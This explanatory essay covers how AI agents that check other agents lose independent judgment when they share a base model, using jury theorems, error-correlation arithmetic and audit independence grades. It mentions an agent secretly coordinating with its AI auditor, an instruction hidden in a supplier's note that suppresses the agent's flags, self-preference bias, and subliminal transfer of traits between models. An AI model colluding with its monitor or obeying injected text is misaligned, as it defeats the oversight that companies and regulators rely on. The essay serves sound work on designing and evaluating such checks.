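# Checks that need independent judgment when AI agents share a base model

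## Checks that rely on independent judgment

Many institutions require more than one person's judgment where a mistake would be serious. A criminal court puts the charge to a jury, a screening clinic has two radiologists read the same image, and a bank holds a large payment until a second employee approves it. A second party judges the same matter as the first, and a disagreement either stops the process or brings in someone else. The second party is useful only if it can notice the first party's mistakes and will report them.

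AI systems have begun to check work as well as do it. Most of them run on a small number of models from a few companies, so two systems with different names and tasks may use the same model. A checker that shares a model with the system it checks is liable to repeat that system's mistakes instead of catching them.

### Six checks and what each one catches

A jury is a group of lay people, twelve in most serious criminal trials in England and the United States, who hear the same evidence and must reach a verdict together. If one juror mishears a witness, misunderstands a forensic test or dislikes the defendant's accent, the others can argue that juror out of it. The jury also helps protect the defendant from the state, because a prosecutor with a weak case and a political motive still has to persuade twelve people who do not work for the government.

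Double reading is common in European breast screening. Two radiologists examine each mammogram, and if they disagree about whether to call the woman back for more tests, either a third radiologist decides or the two discuss the case and decide together. The second reader is there mainly to catch honest mistakes, such as a cancer that the first reader missed because the lesion was faint, the tissue was dense or it was the end of a long shift.

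In peer review, a journal editor sends a manuscript to two or three researchers who know the field and took no part in the work. They look for faulty methods, wrong statistics and conclusions that go further than the data. They usually see the manuscript but not the laboratory, so they are better at catching poor reasoning than invented results.

External audits address a conflict of interest, since the managers who draw up a company's accounts often gain when the accounts look good. An outside audit firm compares a sample of the transactions with invoices and contracts, asks banks to confirm the balances directly, and then gives its opinion on whether the accounts are fair. It looks for both honest misstatements and fraud, which is harder to find because someone is trying to hide it.

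Two-person approval is the most ordinary of the six checks. One employee prepares a payment or a code change, and a colleague must approve it before it takes effect. The colleague mostly catches mistakes, such as a misplaced decimal point or a wrong account number. The rule also makes theft harder, because an employee who wants to steal must recruit an accomplice, who may refuse or report the attempt.

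The separation of powers applies the same idea to a state. One body makes the laws, another carries them out and a third settles disputes about them, and each has some means of stopping the others. For example, a court can annul an unlawful order, and a legislature can refuse to fund a policy. This guards against abuse more than error. An official willing to exceed his authority can be stopped by people in another branch who have no obligation to him.

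Independence has two meanings in these cases. Two radiologists need to make their mistakes on different images, a court and a government minister need to be free of each other's influence, and an auditor needs some of both. The difference between independent errors and independent interests matters when AI takes over a role, because switching models may provide one without changing the other.

A second check can help a lot when its errors are independent of the first's. Suppose two readers each miss 10 cancers in every 100. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same cancer about once in 100 cases, but if they always miss the same cancers, the second reading finds nothing new and the number missed stays at 10. Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result, extends this reasoning to larger groups and also assumes that the members' errors are independent.

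### Foundation models, agents and why so few models serve so many products

A foundation model is a large model that a developer trains on broad data, such as text, images and computer code, and that many products and agents run on. The best known are OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. A company that wants a tool for reading contracts usually adapts a foundation model instead of training its own. It writes instructions for the model or fine-tunes it, which means training it a little further on a collection of contracts. That foundation model is the tool's base model. A contract reader and a medical note-taker can have the same base model without their users knowing it.

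An agent is a system that uses a model to make decisions or take actions with limited human supervision. The model receives a goal and a set of tools, such as a search function, a company database or a payment system. It chooses a step, ordinary software carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next step, until the task is done. An agent that pays invoices might read the invoice, look up the order, compare the amounts and prepare the transfer. An agent that checks invoices does much the same but ends by approving or rejecting the invoice.

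Cost pushes both of them towards the same few suppliers. Training a leading model costs many millions of dollars upfront, while serving one more customer costs little by comparison, so a developer with many customers can spread the training cost in a way a newcomer cannot. It is far cheaper for a business to rent a model than to build one. It sends requests to the developer's model over an application programming interface (API), a connection between two companies' software, and pays for what it uses. In the survey behind the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 63% of financial firms had internal workflows that ran on outside foundation models, and 53% spent less than $100,000 a year on AI. Firms with small budgets still reported advanced use of agents and of generative AI, the kind that writes text or code. The Bank of England's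 *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) linked the growing use of outside suppliers to more complex models and falling outsourcing costs.

Monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same model or on closely related ones. The word comes from farming, where a region that plants a single variety of potato can lose the whole crop to one blight. Monoculture also has advantages. If one model is the most accurate on the market, each firm that adopts it improves its own decisions, and a single well-tested model may be easier to supervise than twenty obscure ones. The harm appears only when someone looks at the decisions together, and a check involves two decisions that must be looked at together.

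In most deployments, a person still decides whether to act on the agent's recommendation. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that, of 196 firms that took part in the UK survey, 80% were already deploying agents but only 2% had given any of them broad autonomy.

That arrangement is under strain. In a speech covered in CNA's *Financial services AI dangers highlighted by regulator's review*, the Bank's deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, called it unrealistic to expect a human to approve everything an agent does. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance judged that the volume and speed of AI-written code were making manual review less and less effective in software, the financial industry's most mature use of AI. For a firm that cannot hire enough reviewers, the obvious substitute is another AI.

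### How concentrated the supply is

Finance has unusually detailed figures because supervisors survey the firms they oversee. In 2024 the three largest suppliers accounted for 44% of the model providers that UK firms reported to the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). When the two bodies repeated the survey for the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the top three held 54% of reported relationships with providers of model APIs, according to Lewis Silkin. Part of the rise may come from the wording, since "model providers" and "model API providers" may not cover the same companies. Both percentages count relationships, not how much work each provider handles. A bank that sends nearly all its requests to one developer and keeps a second for emergencies reports two relationships, so decisions could be more concentrated than the percentages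 suggest.

The Cambridge survey reached 628 organisations in 151 jurisdictions, including 130 central banks and other regulators. Among the financial firms, 76% used OpenAI's models, 57% used Google's, 35% used Anthropic's and 15% used those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. These figures add up to 183%, so the average firm used nearly two of the four suppliers. Many firms therefore already have the models they would need for a check that mixes them, even if they have never arranged their agents that way.

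The same survey found that regulators were also using AI to watch the industry. Of the regulators, 31% had deployed or were piloting it for market surveillance and detecting misconduct, and 27% for supervising controls against money laundering. OpenAI supplied models to 48% of the regulators and three-quarters of the firms, so a supervisor has to ask whether its surveillance tool runs on the model whose output it examines. The overlap does not prove that any tool does, because the survey counted any use of a supplier and some surveillance systems use older statistical methods.

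Outside finance, the figures come mostly from investors, and they conflict. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) polled 100 executives at large companies, and The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast* puts OpenAI's share of their spending on models at about 56%. The executives expected OpenAI to take 53% in 2026, and Anthropic and Google 18% each. A16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* compares these results with a panel of about 1,000 companies, of which around 85% used OpenAI and nearly 55% used Anthropic. Menlo Ventures, another investor, put Anthropic first among US companies in mid-2025 with 32%, ahead of OpenAI with 25% and Google with 20%, according to heise online's *Changing of the guard*. Neither ranking deserves much weight, because a16z holds a stake in OpenAI and Menlo holds one in Anthropic.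 In both, though, three developers take more than three-quarters of the market.

If two AI products are drawn at random, with each supplier's chance of being drawn equal to its market share, the probability that both come from the same supplier is the sum of the squared shares. That probability is about 21% using Menlo's figures and about 35% using the shares that a16z's executives expected for 2026. It is probably a good deal higher for two agents inside one company, because the same department often buys both from a short list of approved suppliers.

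OpenAI supplied the technology for a third of AI uses at the world's 50 largest banks, down from half the year before, according to figures from the benchmarking company Evident in Computer Weekly's *Banks reduce reliance on OpenAI as strategies mature*. Evident's chief executive thought that many leading banks preferred not to tie themselves to one model. Even if the market as a whole becomes less concentrated, a bank can still run its payment agent and its approval agent on the same base model.

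### What two agents can share

Two agents may have more in common than the name of a supplier. The overlap can lie in any of five places:

- The exact model: an agent that prepares payments and an agent that approves them both send their requests to the same version of Claude.
- The model family: the approving agent uses a smaller, cheaper model from the same developer, which trained both models by similar methods on much the same data.
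- The lineage, meaning a model's base model, its training data and any other models whose outputs went into its training: a start-up trains its own model on answers that it collected from GPT, and a customer then buys that model to check GPT's work.
- The instructions and tools: two agents on models from different developers follow one written checklist that omits currency conversion.
- The evidence: two agents on unrelated models read the same scanned contract, and the scan lacks a page.

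Whoever sets up the check can change the instructions, the tools and the evidence without help from a supplier, but the models are harder to inspect. Lewis Silkin reported that in the 2026 UK survey, 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding of the AI systems they had developed themselves, but only 24% did so for systems from outside suppliers. For those, most firms relied on vendors' assurances and contracts instead. Members of the Artificial Intelligence Consortium (2026), a forum that the Bank of England and the FCA run with industry, pointed out that vendors also change their models, often at short notice. If a vendor switches to a new base model, two agents that used different models can end up sharing one, and the customer may learn of it late or never.

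Agents also share cloud services. The three largest cloud companies held 79% of the provider relationships in the 2026 UK survey, up from 73% two years before. A cloud failure is easy to notice because both agents stop, but when a shared model misreads a contract, both agents carry on and agree with each other.

### Whether mixing models repairs the check

Anyone who sets up or judges such a check needs to know how much it weakens when the checker and the agent being checked share a base model. In a review for the FCA, its executive director Sheldon Mills warned that reliance on the same models could lead to correlated behaviour, herding and common points of failure, CNA reported. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) describes a similar worry in a November 2026 paper by European Central Bank researchers, who found that institutions could face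 shared risks even when they used AI for different tasks. Neither account quantifies the damage, which a person would need to know to decide whether to pay for a second judge.

The other question is whether using different models for roles that check one another restores the independence lost when they share one. Some practitioners doubt it. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record members' view that agents' speed, autonomy and common dependencies could produce correlated failures even between firms whose models differ. The members spoke for themselves and not for the Bank or the FCA. A University of St. Gallen study for the insurer Zurich, covered in German in Moneycab's *Versicherer Zurich warnt in Studie vor KI-Risiken*, concluded that spreading work across several AI suppliers can give a false sense of security, because the products mostly rest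 on similar data, designs and assumptions. That conclusion came from 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own managers, so it reflects informed opinion, which may be right about some tasks and wrong about others. Settling the question requires a count of how often two models are wrong on the same cases, and a way to turn that count into the value of an extra judge.

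## Calculating what extra judges add

What an extra judge adds depends on how often each judge errs, how often they err together, and what rule combines their verdicts. Condorcet's jury theorem covers the simplest case to calculate, in which the judges' errors are independent, so one judge's mistakes give no information about another's.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the theorem in 1785. It concerns a group that chooses by majority vote between two answers, one of them correct. If n judges vote, n is odd and each judge is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

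P(n) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

where k is the number of judges who are right and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k judges out of n. Take three judges who are each right 70% of the time. All three are right in 0.7³ = 34.3% of cases and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%, so the majority is right in 78.4%. Five such judges reach 83.7% and nine reach 90.1%.

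Adding two judges can change the verdict only when the existing panel splits by a single vote. If each judge is right 70% of the time, a panel that splits this narrowly is wrong 30% of the time. The new judges correct a wrong verdict if both are right, which happens in 0.3 × 0.7² = 14.7% of these close votes. They overturn a correct verdict if both are wrong, which happens in 0.7 × 0.3² = 6.3%. New judges correct more verdicts than they spoil whenever each judge is right more than 50% of the time.

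By the same arithmetic, a panel is less accurate than a single judge when each judge is right less than half the time. If each judge is right 40% of the time, a majority vote of three is right in 35.2% of cases and a majority vote of nine in 26.7%.

The modern statement in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) assumes that the judges are right or wrong independently of one another and that all of them have the same probability, above one half, of being right. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, add a third premise that the classical version leaves unstated, which is that each judge votes for the answer it believes. A judge with a stake in the outcome may vote for a different answer.

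The assumption that judges are equally skilled matters least for very large panels. *Proving a distribution free generalization of Condorcet* (Owen, Grofman and Feld, 1989) shows that accuracy still approaches 100% as the panel grows if the judges' average competence is above 0.5, and approaches zero if it is below. The assumption of independence is much harder to drop. Dietrich and Spiekermann calculate that if 100,000 voters were each right only 51% of the time, the majority would be correct with a probability of about 0.99999999987. They take that implausibly high figure as a sign that real voters do not err independently.

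### Two reviewers and a false invoice

Suppose two AI reviewers check every invoice before a company pays it, and a flag from either one stops the payment. Each reviewer misses 10% of false invoices. The company pays a false invoice only when both miss it, so the useful number is the probability of a joint miss.

That probability depends on the error correlation, written ρ, which measures how strongly two judges tend to be wrong on the same cases. It is 0 when their errors are unrelated and 1 when they always err together. Statisticians calculate it by taking the probability that both miss, subtracting what independence would predict, and dividing by the spread of the two reviewers' errors. Rearranged, the definition gives

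Pr(both miss) = pA × pB + ρ × √(pA(1 − pA) × pB(1 − pB))

where pA and pB are the two miss rates. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply this formula to an agent and the AI auditor that checks it. When both reviewers have the same miss rate p, it shortens to p² + ρp(1 − p). At a miss rate of 10%, it gives these results:

| Error correlation | Both reviewers miss | False invoices paid, per 10,000 false ones | First reviewer's misses that the second catches |
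|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 100 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 190 | 81% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 460 | 54% |
| 1 | 10% | 1,000 | none |

A correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the share of false invoices that get through, and each further 0.1 adds another 0.9 percentage points. The miss rates and the correlation must both be measured on false invoices alone, because two reviewers passing the same thousand honest invoices doesn't show whether they miss the same false ones.

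By the same formula, a company can sometimes get a better pair by choosing a less accurate second reviewer whose errors are less correlated with the first reviewer's. If the second reviewer misses 20% of false invoices and the correlation is 0.1, 3.2% of false invoices get past both reviewers. If it misses only 10% but the correlation is 0.4, 4.6% get past both.

Correlation can also be negative, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as rare. A second reviewer that specialises in the frauds the first tends to miss could bring the joint miss rate below 1%.

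### The effective number of votes

A designer can summarize how much independent judgment a larger panel contains by calculating its effective number of votes. This is the number of independent judges who would provide as much information as the panel's correlated judges.

To derive it, give each judge a score of 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. The variance of one judge's score, a measure of how much it varies from case to case, is p(1 − p). If n judges err independently, the variance of their average score is p(1 − p)/n, so it shrinks steadily as the panel grows. If any two judges have correlation ρ, each judge's errors partly repeat those of the other n − 1, and the variance of the average becomes

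p(1 − p)/n × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Setting this equal to the variance for some number of independent judges, and solving for that number, gives

effective number of votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Survey statisticians make the same correction when they interview several people from one neighbourhood, because neighbours tend to resemble one another. As n grows, the effective number of votes approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.4, three judges count as 1.67 independent votes, five as 1.92 and nine as 2.14, with a ceiling of 2.5. At 0.1, nine judges count as five votes, and the ceiling is ten. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) calculates 2.18 votes and a ceiling of about 2.6 for a real panel of nine AI judges.

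This number describes the variance of the average vote. It does not by itself give the accuracy of a majority, and two panels with the same effective number can perform very differently. Take two panels of nine judges, where every judge is right 70% of the time and any two judges have a correlation of 0.4:

- On a copying panel, all nine judges repeat one shared answer in 40% of cases and judge independently in the rest. The shared answer is right 70% of the time and an independent majority is right 90.1% of the time, so the panel is right in 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 90.1% = 82.1% of cases.
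- On an uneven panel, the judges never copy, but half of the cases are easy and half are hard. Each judge is right on 99% of the easy cases and 41% of the hard ones. The majority gets almost every easy case right but only 28.8% of the hard ones, or 64.4% overall.

Both panels have 2.14 effective votes, but one is 12 points better than a single judge and the other is almost 6 points worse. The number of effective votes is useful for comparing the redundancy of two proposed panels and for deciding when to stop adding judges, but anyone who needs a panel's accuracy has to measure it on cases with known answers.

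### When a shared cause sets a floor

The common-shock model goes further, because it describes why judges fail together. It assumes that in a fraction γ of cases, some shared cause makes every reviewer miss. In all other cases, each reviewer misses independently with probability q. A single reviewer's miss rate is then γ + (1 − γ)q, and the probability that k reviewers all miss is

γ + (1 − γ) × q^k

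The second term shrinks quickly as reviewers join, but the first does not change. In the invoice example, if a shared cause makes every reviewer miss 4% of the false invoices, q must be 6.25% to keep each reviewer's total miss rate at 10%. Two reviewers then both miss 4.4% of the false invoices, three all miss 4.02%, and no panel misses less than 4%. The third reviewer lowers the joint miss rate by about a third of a percentage point, and each later one lowers it by almost nothing.

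Reliability engineers have long used the same model for pumps, valves and electronic controls that have backups. Their "beta factor" is the share of a component's failures that also affect its backups. In the invoice example, it is 4% divided by 10%, or 0.4. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-critical electronics, expects a beta factor of roughly 0.005 to 0.05 when the backup uses a different design. Their own rough figure for AI judges from seven model families was 0.46, assuming a miss rate of 10%. They caution that those judges scored text and did not carry out audits.

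Several shared causes can add to the floor. Suppose the reviewers' common model makes both of them miss 3% of false invoices, and a faulty scanner they both rely on hides another 1%. If the two causes are independent, the floor is 1 − 0.97 × 0.99, or just under 4%. Giving one reviewer a different model removes the 3% but leaves the 1% from the scanner. This calculation doesn't include the possibility that two reviewers with nothing in common miss the same invoices because some forgeries are harder to spot.

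One reviewer with independent errors would lower the joint miss rate to 1%, which no number of reviewers with a 4% floor can match. Ghanem and Al-Bander treat such a reviewer as an ideal that no company can simply buy. They calculate that a single reviewer from a different vendor leaves 4.91% of faults undetected, while an unlimited number of reviewers running on the same model as the agent they check leaves 9%. Both percentages depend on beta factors that they assumed, so the ranking is more reliable than the size of the gap.

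The floor is also uncertain when the only evidence is a correlation between pairs. Ghanem and Al-Bander used two models to calculate the joint misses of reviewers who each miss 10% of faults and have a pairwise correlation of about 0.44. One was the common-shock model. The other gave each fault its own difficulty, spread smoothly from easy to hard, with no fault that all reviewers are certain to miss.

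| Reviewers | All miss, independent errors | All miss, common shock | All miss, smooth range of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.94% | 4.94% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 4.65% | 3.20% |
| 9 | almost none | 4.64% | 0.94% |

The two models give identical results for one or two reviewers but differ for three or more. The largest common-shock floor that fits the pairwise data is about 4.6%, and the true floor could be anywhere between zero and that figure. Pairwise counts can't distinguish the two models, so someone deciding whether to pay for nine reviewers should count how often three or more miss the same fault.

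### What the theorems on dependent voters allow a designer to conclude

Two agents can make correlated errors without exchanging a message. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes causal independence, where no vote influences another, from probabilistic independence, where no vote gives information about another. A secret ballot ensures only causal independence, because voters who read the same evidence, learned the same methods or sit in the same hot room tend to be right or wrong together. Since the 1980s, theorists have worked out which parts of Condorcet's result still hold under several kinds of dependence.

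One kind is deference, which the statistician Philip Boland and two colleagues analysed in 1989 using a panel with an opinion leader. Each member copies the leader with probability a and otherwise judges alone, with probability p of being right. When the leader is wrong, a member is right only if they don't copy and then judge correctly, which happens with probability (1 − a)p. A very large panel outvotes a mistaken leader only if this is above one half. If members judging alone are right 70% of the time, they must copy less than about 29% of the time. If they copy more often, the panel's accuracy falls towards the leader's own, and the extra judges add nothing.

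In a panel of AI agents, the leader may be a first reviewer whose verdict or draft the others can see. The obvious precaution is to record every verdict before showing it to anyone else. *To Lead or to be Led* (Karge, Burkhardt and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to members of unequal skill and calculates how many are needed to find the right answer despite a leader's influence. *Are good leaders truly good?* (2023) argues that the theorem can fail precisely when the leader is reliable, because that reliability draws the members' beliefs together.

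Lundberg (2017) summarises a 1992 proof by Krishna Ladha that panels with correlated members still approach certainty as they grow, as long as the average correlation between members goes to zero. A panel drawn from a handful of AI developers cannot meet that condition. Suppose a panel draws equally on four developers, and that models from different developers err independently while two judges from the same developer have a correlation of 0.8. As the panel grows, about a quarter of all pairs come from the same developer, so the average correlation settles at 0.2 and the effective number of votes levels off at five. Adding more copies of the four models will not raise that limit, but adding a fifth, unrelated developer would.

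Shared evidence sets a different limit on accuracy. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, modelled jurors who learn about the crime only through one common body of evidence. As the jury grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. If the file on an invoice would mislead even a careful reader in 5 cases out of 100, the panel's accuracy approaches 95% as judges are added. They also showed that in some cases no jury, however large, could establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Once a panel is close to this limit, money is better spent on a second source of evidence, such as a call to the supplier, than on another model to read the same file.

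Dietrich and Spiekermann combined these causes into one theorem. They assume that judges are independent once everything they share is held fixed, including the evidence, the methods and the circumstances of the particular problem. Those shared circumstances will push most judges towards the wrong answer on some problems, so the theorem allows judges to do worse than a coin toss on those problems. It requires only that judges find problems easy at least as often as they find them difficult to the same degree. For example, a 60% chance of being right must be at least as common as a 40% chance.

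Under these assumptions, larger panels are still more accurate than smaller ones, but their accuracy approaches a limit. That limit is the share of easy problems, on which judges do better than chance, plus half the share on which they do exactly as well as chance. If 80% of problems are easy and judges do worse than chance on the other 20%, the limit is 80%. You can't infer this limit from a judge's average accuracy. In one of the paper's examples, half the questions are easy and half are difficult, and advisers are right on 99% of the easy ones and 49% of the difficult ones. A single adviser is right 74% of the time, but a very large panel is right only 50% of the time, because its majority gets nearly every difficult question wrong. The example breaks the paper's condition, since the advisers are often slightly worse than chance and never slightly better.

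Anyone setting up a check should test AI judges separately on each type of case, because an overall accuracy of 74% doesn't show that a majority vote will fail on half the workload. A panel can handle the types of case on which its members score above 50%, but the others need a different kind of judge or different evidence.

### When one better judge beats a panel

Extra judges can lower accuracy even when all the judges are independent and better than chance. Shapley and Grofman, in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy*, give the example of five judges, two of whom are right 90% of the time and three 60%. A majority vote of all five is right only 87.7% of the time, less often than either of the better judges alone, because the three weaker judges can outvote the two better ones.

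Weighting the judges' votes by skill fixes this. For independent judges, the best weight is ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the judge is right. This is about 2.2 for a judge who is right 90% of the time and 0.4 for one who is right 60% of the time. The three weaker judges then affect the outcome only when the two strong ones disagree, and accuracy rises to 92.7%. The weights require a reliable estimate of each judge's skill, which takes cases with known answers, and they are no longer the best weights if the judges' errors are correlated.

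An unweighted majority of three independent judges who are each right 70% of the time cannot match one judge who is right 80% of the time, and nine only just match one at 90%. Correlation makes extra judges even less useful. If judges at 70% copy a shared answer in 40% of cases, even an unlimited number of them reach only 88%, which is still worse than one judge at 90%. Kohli found a similar pattern among the nine AI judges, whose majority did no meaningfully better than the best member on any of the tasks tested. Before adding a judge, it is therefore worth checking whether the same money would buy a single better one.

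### "Flag if any reader flags" and majority rule

The invoice reviewers stop a payment when either one objects, while Condorcet's theorem assumes a majority vote. When any objection stops a payment, one alert reviewer is enough to catch a fraud, but one confused reviewer is enough to hold up an honest invoice. A majority vote corrects a lone reviewer's missed fraud or false alarm, but it also overrules a lone reviewer who correctly spots a fraud.

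Suppose a company receives 10,000 invoices, of which 100 are false. Each of three reviewers misses 10% of the false invoices and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. In the correlated versions below, the three reviewers give one shared verdict in 40% of cases and judge independently in the rest.

| Rule | Errors | False invoices paid | Honest invoices held up |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | – | 10 | 495 |
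| Any of three flags | Independent | 0.1 | 1,412 |
| Any of three flags | Correlation 0.4 | 4.1 | 1,045 |
| Majority of three | Independent | 2.8 | 72 |
| Majority of three | Correlation 0.4 | 5.7 | 241 |

Under majority rule, correlation makes both kinds of error more common. Under the any-flag rule, with correlation, about forty times as many false invoices get through, but fewer honest ones are held up, because reviewers who raise the same false alarm delay one invoice, while independent reviewers would have delayed three. *A note on the probability of at least k successes* gives the general result that positive correlation can help or harm a group's decision, depending on how many votes the rule requires.

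Because reviewers on the same model tend to raise the same false alarms, a company that looks only at false alarms might conclude that they work well together. Counting the false invoices that all of them passed reveals the problem.

The choice of rule depends on what each mistake costs. With or without correlation, the any-flag rule in this example holds up about 500 more honest invoices than the majority rule for each additional fraud it catches. That may be worthwhile if a false invoice costs the company $50,000 and a second look costs $20, but not if most of the frauds are for less than $1,000.

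## Independent errors and independent interests

These calculations count every missed false invoice the same way, whatever the cause. A reviewer may overlook a false invoice because the forgery is good, or may recognise it and approve it anyway because a manager wants it paid. Adding a reviewer with different blind spots helps catch good forgeries. Preventing knowing approval requires a reviewer whom the manager cannot reward, instruct or dismiss. Whoever sets up a check has to decide which of these failures it should catch.

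### What each check relies on

The separation of powers relies on opposed interests. The French philosopher Montesquieu argued in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748) that a judge who also made the laws would have arbitrary power over citizens, and that only power could stop power. James Madison applied this idea in *Federalist No. 51* (1788), an essay defending the proposed US constitution. He wrote that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition", and wanted the officials of each branch to have both the legal means and the personal motives to resist the others. To protect those motives, he wanted them to depend as little as possible on the other branches for their appointment and pay.

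Madison's separation of powers protects citizens from abuse even when the branches think alike, as long as judges gain nothing by giving way to the legislature. It doesn't correct mistakes that a court and a legislature share, such as a false belief about how reliable fingerprint evidence is.

Double reading of mammograms relies on the two radiologists making unrelated errors. They often work for the same screening programme, but this does little harm because neither gains from missing a cancer.

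An external auditor needs independence of interest, error and evidence. She must not answer to the company's managers, gain from them or side with them, because managers could press a friendly auditor to accept flattering accounts. She also needs independence of error, because an auditor who misreads an accounting rule in the same way as the company's staff will approve their mistake. Independence of evidence means that the checker works from records that the checked party did not produce and cannot alter. Even an honest and skilled auditor will approve false accounts if the forger supplied every document she sees, which is why auditors ask banks to confirm balances directly.

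Each kind has its own test question:

- Error: when the first judge is wrong about a case, is the second more likely than usual to be wrong about it too?
- Interest: if the checked party wanted a bad decision to go through, could it reward, instruct, replace or retrain the checker?
- Evidence: if the checked party falsified its records, would the checker see anything that contradicted them?

Answering the first question requires counting errors on cases with known answers. Contracts, reporting lines and system permissions largely settle the other two before the check starts. In a payments department, a check for duplicate invoices depends mostly on the first question, a check on payments ordered by a senior manager depends on the second, and a check for forged invoices depends on the third.

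### Grading an audit on three scales

Under professional audit rules, an auditor is either independent or not. Ghanem and Al-Bander instead give three grades for independence, each from 0 to 3, in audits where an AI agent is the auditor, the audited party or both.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What technology the two sides share | What the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | The same model, instructions, safeguards, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
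| 1 | A second team with the same reporting line | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but a different model version | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited party pays | At most a cloud service | Signed logs that reveal any later change |
| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays the auditor | No AI component, and the auditor has its own route to the data | Attested records, which secure hardware certifies as they are created |

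The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because someone seeking an undeserved good opinion needs only one weak point. An auditor appointed by a regulator therefore gets 0 if it uses the audited party's model and believes that party's own account. If a supplier refuses to disclose its model's lineage, the technology grade cannot exceed 1.

The evidence grade concerns tampering, but a log nobody altered can still be incomplete. One company that graded its own records on this scale had to exclude 82 readings because they might have been partial. Of these, 74 had stopped at exactly its instrument's size limit. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to include a statement of what it covers and what it leaves out.

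They then calculated how well different audits would perform on an agent that matches invoices to orders and flags discrepancies. They considered four faults: an instruction hidden in a supplier's note that stops the agent from raising a flag, a duplicate invoice with altered payee details, an operator who rewrites the log afterwards, and secret coordination between the agent and the auditing agent. The chance that an audit reveals a fault is the chance that the auditor catches what the agent missed, multiplied by the chance that the auditor reports it. That chance is zero if the available records would show no trace of the fault. The worst case is the fault that the audit is least likely to reveal.

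| Audit | Grades for control, technology and evidence | Faults found, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family, provider's logs | 1, 0, 1 | 0% |
| External firm, same model family, tamper-evident records | 2, 0, 2 | 8.9% |
| Internal team, different models, attested records | 1, 3, 3 | 51.6% |
| Regulator's auditor, different models, provider's logs | 3, 3, 1 | 0% |
| Regulator's auditor, different models, attested records | 3, 3, 3 | 85.9% |

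The calculation assumes that nine in ten misses within one model family have a shared cause, so the external firm catches only 9.9% of the faults, though it reports 90% of what it catches. The internal team catches about 86% of the faults. It answers to the same managers, so it reports only 60% of what it catches, or 51.6% of all the faults.

That figure reflects more than a change of model, because the internal team in the table combines models from several vendors with fixed software rules that match invoices to orders. The calculation assumes that this combination leaves only 5% of misses with a shared cause. The software rules don't help with hidden instructions or secret coordination. If the mix of vendors reduces shared misses on those two faults only as much as the judge panel in the previous section suggests, the result falls to 30.6%. Attestation contributes nothing to the gap, because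 none of the four faults needs more than tamper-evident records.

Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed the values behind these results, as they did for their figures in the previous section. The calculation also leaves out false alarms, so an auditor that flagged everything would score perfectly. The ranking of the two middle audits is more robust than the percentages, but it can still reverse. At the lower catch rate behind the 30.6%, the internal team does worse than the external firm if it reports fewer than about 17% of the faults it catches, which could happen in a company whose managers suppress audit findings. The external firm could also use a different vendor's model and tools, which would raise its worst case from 8.9% to 45.8%.

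### Whether copies of one model can have opposed interests

The control grade concerns the people behind an auditing agent. It is harder to say whether two agents running on the same model can take opposite sides. An agent has no salary or career, so its interest here means the outcome its instructions and training push it towards. If a company tells one copy of a model to argue for the buyer and another to argue for the seller, the copies have different instructions but identical training. Their interests are opposed only to the extent that their instructions override their training when the instructions and training conflict.

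Training can bias an AI judge towards one side without any instruction to favour it. AI judges tend to prefer text that they would have written themselves, which is known as self-preference. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a measurement of 0.520 for GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, where 0 would mean no bias. Familiarity may explain it, since a model finds its own phrasing easy to predict and may score predictable text more highly. The bias would then be an error, but it would favour the same party every time, as a sympathetic checker would. An approval agent that reads a written justification from a payment agent on the same model would lean towards approving the payment. The measurement concerned preferences between texts, so it is weak evidence about payments. A company can still limit the risk simply by having the approval agent compare amounts and account numbers before it reads any justification.

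One model can also acquire another's leanings through subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. In the usual experiment, researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers, then fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than before, although its fine-tuning data never mentioned them. In the standard set-up, which *Mechanist* (2026) describes, the teacher and the student start from the same base model. Cloud and colleagues did not see the effect when the base models differed.

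*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student may pick up a trait related to the teacher's instead of the trait itself, so a test for the teacher's exact trait can miss the transfer.

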